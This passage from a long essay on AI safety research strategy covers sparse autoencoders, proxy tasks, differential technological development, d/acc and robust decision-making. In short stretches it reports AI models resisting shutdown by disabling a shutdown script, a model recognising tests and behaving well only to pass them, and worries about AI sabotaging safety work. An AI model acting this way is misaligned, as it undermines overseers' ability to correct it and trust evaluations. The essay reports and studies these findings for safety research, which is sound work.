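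The score was the chance that a detector would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing earns 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both familiar sets and above 0.99 on the unfamiliar one. A detector using one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A detector using about twenty entries fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt lists alone. On unfamiliar prompts, these scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original lists, or 0.039 lower after the extra training, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

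The autoencoder helped the team find a fault in its data. One of the best entries for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. Correcting the data probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of direction. In hindsight, they were not sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have done better, since harmful intent, for example, may be too vague an idea to build from a few simple concepts. They gave more weight to the number of disappointing results elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding autoencoders to a set of simple detectors gave no consistent improvement, and that simpler methods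 could find the same kinds of fault in data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an informal account of that work, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked harder for a strong simple method to compare with. That project shared two authors with the work by Smith and colleagues, so the two were not fully independent. But other groups had also reported poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models, remove knowledge from them, or detect deception.

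In March 2025, the team announced that it was lowering the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. It kept using them to explore unexpected behaviour, but argued that convincing successes would have been easier to find if the method were a great advance, and that the field had probably invested too much in it.

### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

Nine months later, the Google DeepMind team set out a general method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends choosing an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that measures progress toward that goal on today's models. It advises trying the simplest methods first. Researchers who prefer to explore can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, but are then expected to find a task that confirms their insight or move on. The team aims to know within two weeks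 whether a direction shows promise, and advises against extending the period more than once.

Its main example is a problem Anthropic had while testing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal numbers on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted this direction while the model worked, bad behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the work that had gone into them.

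Google DeepMind also investigated why its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The team began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to study its internal computations. The research group Palisade later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain the resistance in every model.

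The autoencoder case suggests that fast feedback helps only when it measures progress towards the goal. In 2024 the team could quickly calculate a reconstruction score for every new autoencoder, but by its own account it learned little about whether the method would be useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, shows how misleading such a score can be. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, three out of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Before choosing a proxy, the Google DeepMind team therefore asks whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to their goal.

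This method still involves some planning beyond the next step. The team starts its focused projects from a theory of change and uses it to choose the North Star, so it plans backward for a step or two before working forward. It also values work that could pay off within two to five years, because of its views on when AGI might arrive.

Lindsey's group relies more on research taste. It began its work on test awareness because researchers were curious what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. In another project, the group started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a definite goal before finding a measurable direction in the model that corresponded to its usual helpful character. Google DeepMind thinks that requiring a proxy task at the start might have prevented this project from making progress. But it also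 points out that Lindsey's group has excellent taste and early access to new models, where interesting findings are easier to make. A student without that access has less reason to expect the same approach to work.

### The case for full understanding

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Days after the team's statement, a researcher working on full understanding published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. It argues that the field has made plenty of progress and that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

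In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of looking for a better way to read an ordinary one. They trained language models in which most of the connection weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed everything the model did not need. This often left a small circuit whose parts corresponded to natural concepts. For a model of a given size, making the circuits clearer in this way also makes the model less capable, and nobody has shown that the method is practical for the largest models.

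Researchers also dispute whether the circuits are real. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the removal procedure can produce circuits that the original model did not use. People who want full understanding need a quick way to catch their own mistakes as much as the pragmatists do. Some have proposed understanding one-layer models completely before moving to two layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's ordinary neurons, which many researchers had dismissed as too confusing to read, describe its computations with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do. This is a different reason to continue, because it means the failure of sparse autoencoders is little evidence that people can't trace a model's circuits.

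Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the pragmatic approach in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post. He argued that people can rarely identify a theory of change for the most important discoveries in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI even if nobody "solves" alignment. Ngo's examples show that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but judging how often it does would also require counting the curious researchers who found nothing.

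### Why a simple rule can beat a detailed model

Statisticians divide a forecast's average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's forecasts miss on average. Variance is how much those forecasts change when the method is given different data. Noise is whatever nobody could predict. A simple rule usually has more bias because it leaves things out, while a detailed model usually has more variance because it has more parts to estimate.

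Suppose a simple rule always guesses 2 too high, which gives it a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A detailed model is right on average, but with *n* observations its forecasts have a variance of 36/*n*. With four observations that variance is 9, so the simple rule forecasts better even though the detailed model describes the world more accurately. With nine observations they do equally well, and with 36 the variance falls to 1, so the detailed model is clearly better.

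In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found the same effect in finance. An investor who wants the best balance of risk and return can estimate each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how it moves with the returns of the other assets, and use these estimates to calculate how much of each asset to buy. She can also just divide her money equally among them. They compared equal division with fourteen elaborate methods on seven datasets, and none of the fourteen consistently gave a better return for the risk taken than equal division did.

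Dividing money equally among assets can beat optimising a portfolio because optimising requires so many estimates. With 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns and 325 measures of how returns vary and move together. DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that, in conditions like those of the American stock market, she would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before optimising beat equal division. With 50 assets, she would need about 6,000 months. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data.

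A strategist has much less evidence than an investor, because research directions have no record of past returns. This is a strong reason to distrust a calculation that puts 37 per cent of a budget into interpretability and 4 per cent into theory. The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen defend simple rules on related grounds, for people who can't estimate the long-run effects of their choices.

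Equal division also has weaknesses. Someone has to draw up the list, and a funder who splits "interpretability" into three entries gives it three shares instead of one. Research directions may also differ in value far more than investments do. Suppose one direction out of ten is worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each. Equal division yields 10.9 on average. A strategist who puts everything into one direction, and picks the best only one time in five, averages 20.8. In that case, even poor judgement would be worth using if it was better than chance.

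### Searching without a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley ran computer experiments that give some support to Vaintrob's advice to fill in the map. They used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that steered a robot through a maze. In one version, the networks that brought the robot nearest to the exit produced the next generation. In the other, which they called novelty search, the networks that reproduced were those whose robots finished in places unlike those where earlier robots had finished, regardless of their distance from the exit.

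In a difficult maze with dead ends close to the exit, selecting robots by their distance from the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. To reach the exit, a robot first had to move away from it. Robots that did so scored poorly on distance, so their descendants died out. Novelty search kept them because they had gone somewhere new.

A safety researcher can get stuck in the same way if she rejects every project that doesn't bring her visibly closer to controlling superintelligence. But novelty search worked partly because the maze was small and enclosed, so the robots eventually ran out of new dead ends. When Lehman and Stanley removed the outer wall, novelty search usually failed too, because a robot could always find somewhere new by wandering further away. AI research has no such boundary, so researchers need some sense of which new directions are worth exploring.

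### How far to go from what is known

Carnehl and Schneider (2024), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, treat this as an economic problem. In their model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions have similar answers. Someone who knows the answer at one point can guess the answers nearby, but her uncertainty, measured as variance, grows in proportion to the distance from that point. People act on a guess only if its variance is below a limit, *q*.

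When a researcher answers a question at distance *d* beyond the edge of knowledge, society can also make better guesses about everything in between. For distances up to 4*q*, the value of the discovery is

V(*d*) = *d* − *d*²/(6*q*).

The best step is 3*q*, which is worth 1.5*q*. A step of *q* is worth about 0.83*q* because it covers few new questions, and a step of 4*q* is worth only 1.33*q* because the guesses in the middle are poor.

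Researchers in the model take shorter steps than this. They bear the cost of the search, and a more distant answer is harder to find, so they settle for a step between 2*q* and 3*q*. They also fail more often than would be best for society. A funder could help by making research cheaper, but sometimes it should pay for a "moonshot", a discovery further away than the best single step.

A moonshot at a distance of 6*q* is worth only about 1.15*q* at first, because so much of the gap remains uncertain. But the next researcher can fill in the middle, and she is less likely to fail because she has a known answer on either side. The two discoveries together are worth 3*q*. In one of Carnehl and Schneider's examples, a first step of 3*q*, the best on its own, followed by an ordinary researcher's step of 2.1*q* is worth about 2.87*q*. Moonshots are worthwhile when research is neither very cheap nor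 very expensive and the funder is patient. A discovery much further out would be too remote to guide anybody.

This complicates the team's three-year choice, because a two-week limit encourages short steps. If every researcher adopts it, nobody will attempt a discovery that becomes useful only when others have built on it. A funder could correct this by supporting a few distant projects and judging them by whether they give other people new questions to work on. But a funder who expects AGI within five years cannot be as patient as the model requires. Carnehl and Schneider also assume that all questions are equally important, whereas in AI safety some may matter enormously and others hardly at all. In their main analysis, they also assume that the funder can secure the first moonshot without cost.

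### What happens without repeated trials

These examples of local rules come from settings with clear feedback, so they may not carry over to AI research. An investor sees returns every month. Lehman and Stanley could try thousands of robots and knew when one had reached the exit. Hertwig and colleagues defend simple rules in competitive settings with a computer tournament that covered 969 environments, but they too could score every game. The same doubt applies to physics, Vaintrob's own example, because, as one reader pointed out, physicists have almost unlimited data and can easily check a theory.

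Another participant answered that people who study neural networks have even more data and can check their ideas even more easily, although what they want to understand is messier. This is true of today's models, because a researcher can run the same prompt a million times and change any number inside the network. But she can't test a system more capable than any that exists, and she might not get a chance to revise the rule after a failure with that system.

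The best evidence for local rules therefore applies to the part of the problem that researchers can already test. How far it applies to the rest depends on whether future systems resemble present ones. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post gave an example of how they might differ. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", but a more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter preferred to train models to be wary of such tricks and then test methods on them. Google DeepMind doubts that findings from very artificial models will carry over, so it demands a better justification for using them. Each side worries that the other's tests will give fast feedback that does not apply to future systems.

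### Legible and illegible problems

Vaintrob accuses planners of searching where it is easiest to look, but people who follow feedback can make the same mistake by choosing problems with a numerical score and neglecting harder ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a performance score end up pursuing only the score. Google DeepMind accepts part of this criticism. A lie detector that recognises only an explicit thought such as "I should lie now" might do perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for flaws in its proxy measures and replace any that no longer match the goal.

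That remedy doesn't help when nobody has a proxy for the problem. In late 2025 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, distinguished between legible and illegible safety problems. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a legible problem well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until it is solved. An example is a model that readily explains how to build a bomb. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may allow the release anyway. An AI that gave subtly bad advice about moral questions could be one, because few people would notice and fewer would agree on what was wrong.

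Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm. If leaders are waiting only for those problems to be solved, solving them brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. He thought researchers could do more good by working on illegible problems, or by making them legible.

Dai's argument depends on leaders delaying release until known faults are corrected. If a company would release its model anyway, correcting a fault prevents harm without bringing the release forward. The argument is strongest for faults that would embarrass a company immediately, because the company has strong reason to correct them before release and can pay its own engineers to do it. It is weaker for problems such as hidden deception, which leaders may understand in principle but still underestimate.

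Ordinary empirical work can also make an obscure problem legible. Researchers had discussed for years whether models would behave differently when tested, but Google DeepMind knew of only minor examples before 2025. Lindsey's team raised the measured rate of bad behaviour from zero to about 8 per cent, a result that was hard to ignore for anyone deciding whether to release a model. But when a problem has no good proxy, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting until models are more capable. If the problem becomes visible only after companies already rely on the systems involved, waiting is the mistake Dai warns about.

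Favoring neglected problems gives some protection against this bias, since an illegible problem will probably have few people working on it. The team in the toy example followed this rule when it chose the advice problem. But a strategist can't judge how neglected a problem is until she has noticed it.

More fundamentally, Dai objects to using rules at all. In the discussion with Ngo, he argued that the world is too complicated and changes too quickly to rely on shortcuts worked out in advance, whether virtues or curiosity. Good strategy, he said, takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences. He added that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Hertwig and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from uncertainty.

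Dai had conceded that people are very bad at this kind of reasoning, and Ngo replied that this was a reason to prefer strategies that need less of it. Dai answers such arguments by saying that rules worked better when the world changed slowly and people had time to correct them. Both positions allow local rules in the detector project, because the team can discover a mistake in two weeks. In the advice project, the team might not discover one for years, so it would have to rely more on argument.

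## Favouring research that helps safety more than capability

Nobody knows when someone will build a quantum computer that can break the encryption protecting bank accounts and state secrets, but cryptographers are already working on new ciphers because they want them in use before then. *Differential Technology Development* uses this example to show that people can prepare for a technology without knowing when it will arrive, as long as they know which of two technologies they would rather have first.

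A strategist can reason about AI in the same way. Whether AGI arrives in three years or thirty, and whatever methods produce it, people would be safer if a reliable test for deception existed before an AI that could deceive its developers. This is the case for differential progress, or advancing protective technology and knowledge faster than the dangerous kind. Differential progress is easier to apply than planning back from a scenario, because the strategist may prefer the same order in every column of her table. It also answers Wei Dai's objection to curiosity as a guide, because someone who cares about the order of discoveries has a reason to turn down a promising project that would bring the danger sooner.

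### From Bostrom to Sandbrink

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in *Existential risks* (2002). He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to come before new biological weapons. He thought nobody could completely enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial value, and for some technologies, such as nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order.

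Bostrom also put superintelligence on his list of technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them survive other dangers. Sandberg reports that alignment researchers now use the principle mainly to argue for developing safety methods before more powerful AI. The two preferences are compatible, but they conflict over speed, because each year of waiting gives safety researchers more time but also leaves the world exposed to other risks for longer.

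Bostrom's argument assumes what he later called the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. Sandberg points out that nothing obvious stopped people from inventing vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and that vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

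He also reviewed past attempts to ban technologies. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail when people could make the technology cheaply and out of sight, or had strong reasons to want it. No ban was completely effective. AI has features of both groups. Training the largest models takes large, visible data centres, which is why *AI 2040* relies on controlling chips, but many companies and governments want the results.

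Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's suggestion into a method for governments, companies and funders. Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories. The AI examples here are only illustrations:

| Category | Effect | Older example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe | Nuclear weapons | An AI that breaks into computers unaided |
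| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Code locks on nuclear weapons | Training that makes the AI refuse to attack |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without changing the risky technology | Vaccines against weaponised viruses | Software with fewer faults to exploit |
| Substitute | Offers similar benefits at less risk | Solar power instead of coal | A limited tool that can only check code |

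The method works only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, but they have since become more cautious. The 2022 version of *Differential technology development* proposed a "responsible innovation principle", while the 2023 revision describes one way to generate options that people should then examine more broadly.

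Sandberg gives a good reason for caution. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. He was told the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers then used a translation of his book in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He considers general-purpose technologies, which would include AI, especially hard to judge.

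He is more hopeful about speeding up progress. The price of solar panels falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11 per cent of its original price. Early research in a neglected field also tends to yield the most knowledge for the money. A funder can therefore change the pace of a small safety field more easily than that of a large, mature one.

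A protective project also needs only one funder. If ten funders consider it independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of seeing its value, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one pays for it. Unfortunately, if ten laboratories independently assess a dangerous project, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is also 89 per cent.

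### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed the best-known later version. Fortune (2023) reported that he wrote his essay "My techno-optimism" in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the picture that summed up his view. A boy chased by a bear stands at a fork in the road, where one branch leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. He has to choose carefully, but because of the bear he cannot stay where he is.

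Buterin called his approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, although the *d* can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filtration, secure software and tools that help the public judge disputed claims. He disagrees with Bostrom, who had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it could reduce many threats. Buterin counts a central authority that watches everyone as one of those threats. Investors quickly took up Buterin's approach. By 2024, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had a programme for companies building defensive technology, which offered a living stipend for twelve weeks and gave the incubator an option to invest $250,000.

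In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, people would not have time to build all the defences he proposed, so they would also have to slow the dangerous work. Bostrom's definition had included slowing dangerous work as well as speeding up beneficial work, but Buterin had written little about slowing in his first essay.

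Buterin responded with two proposals. The first was legal liability for harm done by AI, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, giving them a strong reason to secure it. The second, if liability was not enough, was to give governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures a week from major international bodies. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. Both measures are meant to give people time to build the defences. He regards them as stopgaps because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later.

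In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin recommended defences that "armor the sheep" over those that "hunt down all the wolves". In the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, one reader doubted that anyone would build such defences before the first disaster, since even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. Elsewhere, another reader objected that the most capable AI systems in the AI 2027 story work together and would be designing the defences, so they could leave weaknesses in them. This objection is weaker for defences that people finish before any AI can plan such sabotage, which is a reason to start early.

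Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay "AI for AI safety", part of his series on the alignment problem, applies differential progress to work done by AI systems. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps companies build still better AI. In the other, AI helps people with the three security factors he had already identified: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. This help could include alignment research, better forecasting, stronger computer security and ways to check compliance with agreements. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can help a great deal with this work but cannot yet overpower the people using them. Capability restraint would lengthen that period.

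Carlsmith takes seriously the objections that people may be unable to tell good AI safety work from bad, that a model may deliberately do the safety work poorly, and that the period may be too short to use. But his proposal gives strategists another choice. For example, the team of five could build the tests and data that would let AI systems secure thousands of programs, instead of securing one program themselves.

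### A race with invented numbers

A simple model shows what the strategist should try to improve. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that safety methods good enough for a dangerous AI capability need another 60 months, and that the capability itself needs 48. For 12 months, the world will have the danger without the protection. The team can do one of two projects, and each would also speed up the dangerous capability a little:

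| Choice | Safety ready | Danger arrives | Shortfall | Safety months saved per capability month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | Month 60 | Month 48 | 12 months | – |
| Large project | Month 54 | Month 46 | 8 months | 3 |
| Small project | Month 59 | Month 47.9 | 11.1 months | 10 |

The reduction in the shortfall is

months saved for safety − months saved for capability.

If a large project advances safety by 6 months and capability by 2, it reduces safety's lag behind capability by 4 months. A small project that advances safety by 1 month and capability by 0.1 reduces the lag by only 0.9 months. A strategist who chose the project with the higher ratio of safety to capability progress would pick the small one and lose most of the benefit. The small project is the better use of money only if it costs less than 22.5 per cent as much as the large one and the team can find enough similar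 projects.

The difference also matters more than the ratio when estimating risk. If each month of shortfall carries a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 31 per cent with neither project, 29 per cent with the small one and 22 per cent with the large one. Adding ten years to both starting dates changes none of these figures. The main attraction of differential progress is that a strategist can be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive and still choose the right project.

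The model leaves out most of what makes the real choice difficult. It assumes that the strategist knows how many months each project saves, that safety is a single task that can be completed, and that companies will use the safety methods as soon as they are ready. Some safety work cannot begin until more capable systems exist, so delaying capability may delay safety too. A project that brings the danger forward by two months also takes two months from everyone else who is preparing, including legislators and others whose work is not counted in the 60 months. The model also gives no value to the good that more capable AI might do.

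### Avoiding capability externalities

Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises safety researchers to avoid capability externalities, which are side effects that make AI systems more capable in general. It recommends measuring a method's effect on both safety and general abilities such as reasoning and planning. If safety has improved only as much as it usually does when models become more capable, the researchers have not made differential progress.

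One of its examples is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Image classifiers that do better on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a picture, also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But the trend suggests that even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88 per cent on anomaly detection, where guessing would score 50. Doing better would require a method that improves detection at a given level of accuracy, which is the kind of work the rule favours.

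The rule can also help a strategist divide up a vague goal. "Truthful AI" combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the system internally represents as true). Work on accuracy makes a system more capable at almost everything, but work on calibration and honesty adds much less capability, so a strategist who worries about deception can fund those two. The series expresses a similar concern about training models on human preferences. People prefer answers from smarter models, so training a model to please them is likely to make it more capable as well.

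The team of five could apply the rule to its own options. A deception detector that only reads a finished model does not change the model's capabilities. Evaluation tools are a less clear case, because a company could train its models to do well on a difficult planning test. People disagree about how much safety research speeds up capability in practice, so the team should check for this effect rather than assume it is small.

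A strategist who followed the rule strictly would reject the large project in the race model and choose the small one, although the large one cuts the shortfall more than four times as much. According to the series, which is not quite that strict, capability gains may be worth accepting if safety cannot advance without them, but researchers do not need to spend years on general capabilities first. A strict rule is easier to apply impartially, however, because researchers can measure whether a method raised a model's test scores. They can only guess how many months sooner it will make a dangerous capability arrive, and people who like their own project will tend to guess low. A doctoral student would probably do well to follow the strict version, while a funder comparing large programmes should also estimate the difference in months, even if only roughly.

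Some people think the rule excludes the most useful work. One commenter on an AI safety forum argued that making AI learn from fewer examples looks like ordinary capability research, but might be necessary for teaching AI what people value. The commenter compared this to computer security in the 1980s, when someone who wanted future computers to be secure might have done the most good by promoting an alternative to the programming language C, whose design led to many security faults. On this view, strategists should look for capabilities that safe AI needs and dangerous AI does not. Developing those capabilities would still be differential progress, but the argument would also let almost any capability researcher describe her work as safety research.

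### Disputes over what counts as defence

People have long found it easy to call their own inventions protective. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen observes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. He also shows why classifying technologies as defensive or offensive by their effects does not solve the problem. A group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that does not make the vaccine an offensive technology. He thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, although people can be sincerely wrong about that too.

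A strategist can guard against convenient labels by asking for more detail. Sandberg suggests that a technical fix should act directly on the problem, that people should be able to judge it by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and that it should improve on something that already works. An air filter meets all three conditions, because anyone can measure how much virus remains in the air. A company's claim that it must build superintelligence first to keep the world safe meets none of them, because the benefit depends on what the company does afterwards.

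Tools that help both attackers and defenders are harder to deal with. A program that finds faults in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Bostrom considered such developments neutral for security unless a responsible country made them, but every country is likely to think itself responsible. A better answer is to give owners the program first. If they repair the faults it finds, an attacker who gets it later will find fewer. A strategist can also choose work that gives attackers less to use, such as formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers intended. Neither approach protects people who never install the repaired software.

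Critics also doubt that anyone can change the order in which technologies are developed. Some defences depend on the technology they defend against, so the dangerous technology has to come first. Even when the defence could come first, someone has to pay for it, and Nielsen sees this as a gap in Buterin's proposal. Safety is often a public good: people benefit whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen points out that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asks exactly how Buterin would change the market.

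Part of Buterin's answer in 2025 was a scheme called deep funding. Jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, rather than estimating what each project is worth to humanity. AI models trained to match the jurors' answers fill in the comparisons they did not make. Buterin prefers comparisons because people judge large totals badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number saved was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The scheme could help a funder divide a budget among projects whose contributions people can already see. But it does not raise the money, and jurors would have much more trouble comparing defences against an AI that does not exist.

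Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. He notes that people have usually seen a threat and then found ways to control it, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That would not work for a recipe for ruin, and he thinks the only sensible policy would be for nobody to discover it. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, building defences first is a good start, but there would also be some knowledge that a strategist should want nobody to look for, either before or after the defences are built.

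## Spreading bets and planning to adapt

Even a strategist who supports only protective research has many projects to choose from, and the best one depends on how AI develops. She could choose a project that would do acceptably in many futures rather than the best one for the most likely future. Analysts call this a robust choice, though the project may not be the best in any of those futures.

British pandemic planning is a good argument for building capabilities that would help in many scenarios. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the government's risk register. As Mengesha, Collins and colleagues recount in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the preparations failed against Covid-19 because they did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Even the most likely detailed scenario can be very unlikely to happen as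 described. Laboratories that could quickly develop a test for any new virus would have helped against either pandemic influenza or Covid-19.

Robust choices also help people who disagree about the future. Suppose half of a laboratory thinks today's methods will lead to AGI and the other half thinks they won't. They can choose a project that both halves consider useful, even if they never settle the argument.

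### One table, several answers

Suppose the team of five with three years of funding considers three scenarios. In one, today's methods continue and lead to AGI. In another, a new paradigm replaces them. In the last, governments coordinate a slowdown. The scores are invented:

| | Methods continue | New paradigm | Coordinated slowdown | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
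| Current models | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5.67 | 2 | 8 |
| Foundational theory | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5.33 | 0 | 10 |
| Evaluation tools | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 | 4 | 6 |

If the team gives each scenario the same weight and picks the option with the highest expected value, it chooses current models. Decision theorists call this rule Laplace's criterion.

Maximin, the rule of comparing options by their worst score, favours evaluation tools because they never score below 4.

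Under minimax regret, the team picks the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is the best score available there minus the option's own score. If a new paradigm arrives, theory has the best score, 10, so evaluation has a regret of 6 and current models have a regret of 8. The team again picks evaluation.

Now suppose the team reads more about the limits of today's methods and changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Theory becomes the best bet, with an expected value of 7.2, against 4.8 for evaluation and 4.2 for current models, even though it had the worst score and the largest regret in the table.

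None of the scores changed, so the reversal comes from the weights. Using equal weights means assuming a one in three chance of a new paradigm. If the team keeps the chance of a slowdown at 20 per cent, theory scores higher than current models once the chance of a new paradigm passes about 43 per cent. The team should therefore find out whether that chance is nearer 30 or 60 per cent before debating whether a score should be 5 or 6.

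Maximin and minimax regret ignore the weights, so they still favour evaluation. Ignoring the weights is an advantage if nobody has any basis for them, but it wastes any evidence the team has. In this table, evaluation has the highest expected value only if the chance of a slowdown is above one half. A team that thinks a slowdown is less likely than that but still chooses evaluation gives up some expected value for protection against a bad outcome.

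Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, which is that an option the team rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone suggests a fourth direction that would score 15 under a new paradigm, −2 if today's methods continue, and 0 in a slowdown. Its largest regret is 12, so the team rejects it. But adding it raises evaluation's largest regret to 11, because the team could have had 15 under a new paradigm. Theory's largest regret is still 10, so under this rule the team should switch from evaluation to theory.

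### How Robust Decision Making works

In 1982, a British fleet spent two months sailing to the South Atlantic to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. RAND had detailed computer models of combat, and everyone knew which forces would fight. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict what would happen. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics doubted that insight was useful if it came from a prediction nobody could trust.

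Robert Lempert, who tells this story in the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, thinks the sceptics should have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, sets out a method for using models in that way. It has five steps:

1. The people making the decision list their goals, the strategies open to them and the main uncertainties, and describe how these affect one another, usually in a computer model.
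2. Analysts run each strategy through a large number of possible futures without first agreeing how likely each future is.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. They compare what each strategy would gain and lose under those conditions.
5. They revise the strategies to deal with the failures, add new futures, and test again.

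An early study by Lempert and a colleague compared four ways to deal with greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how fast clean technology would become cheaper and how much damage climate change would do. All 1,611 futures they generated matched the historical record from 1950 to 2000, but emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

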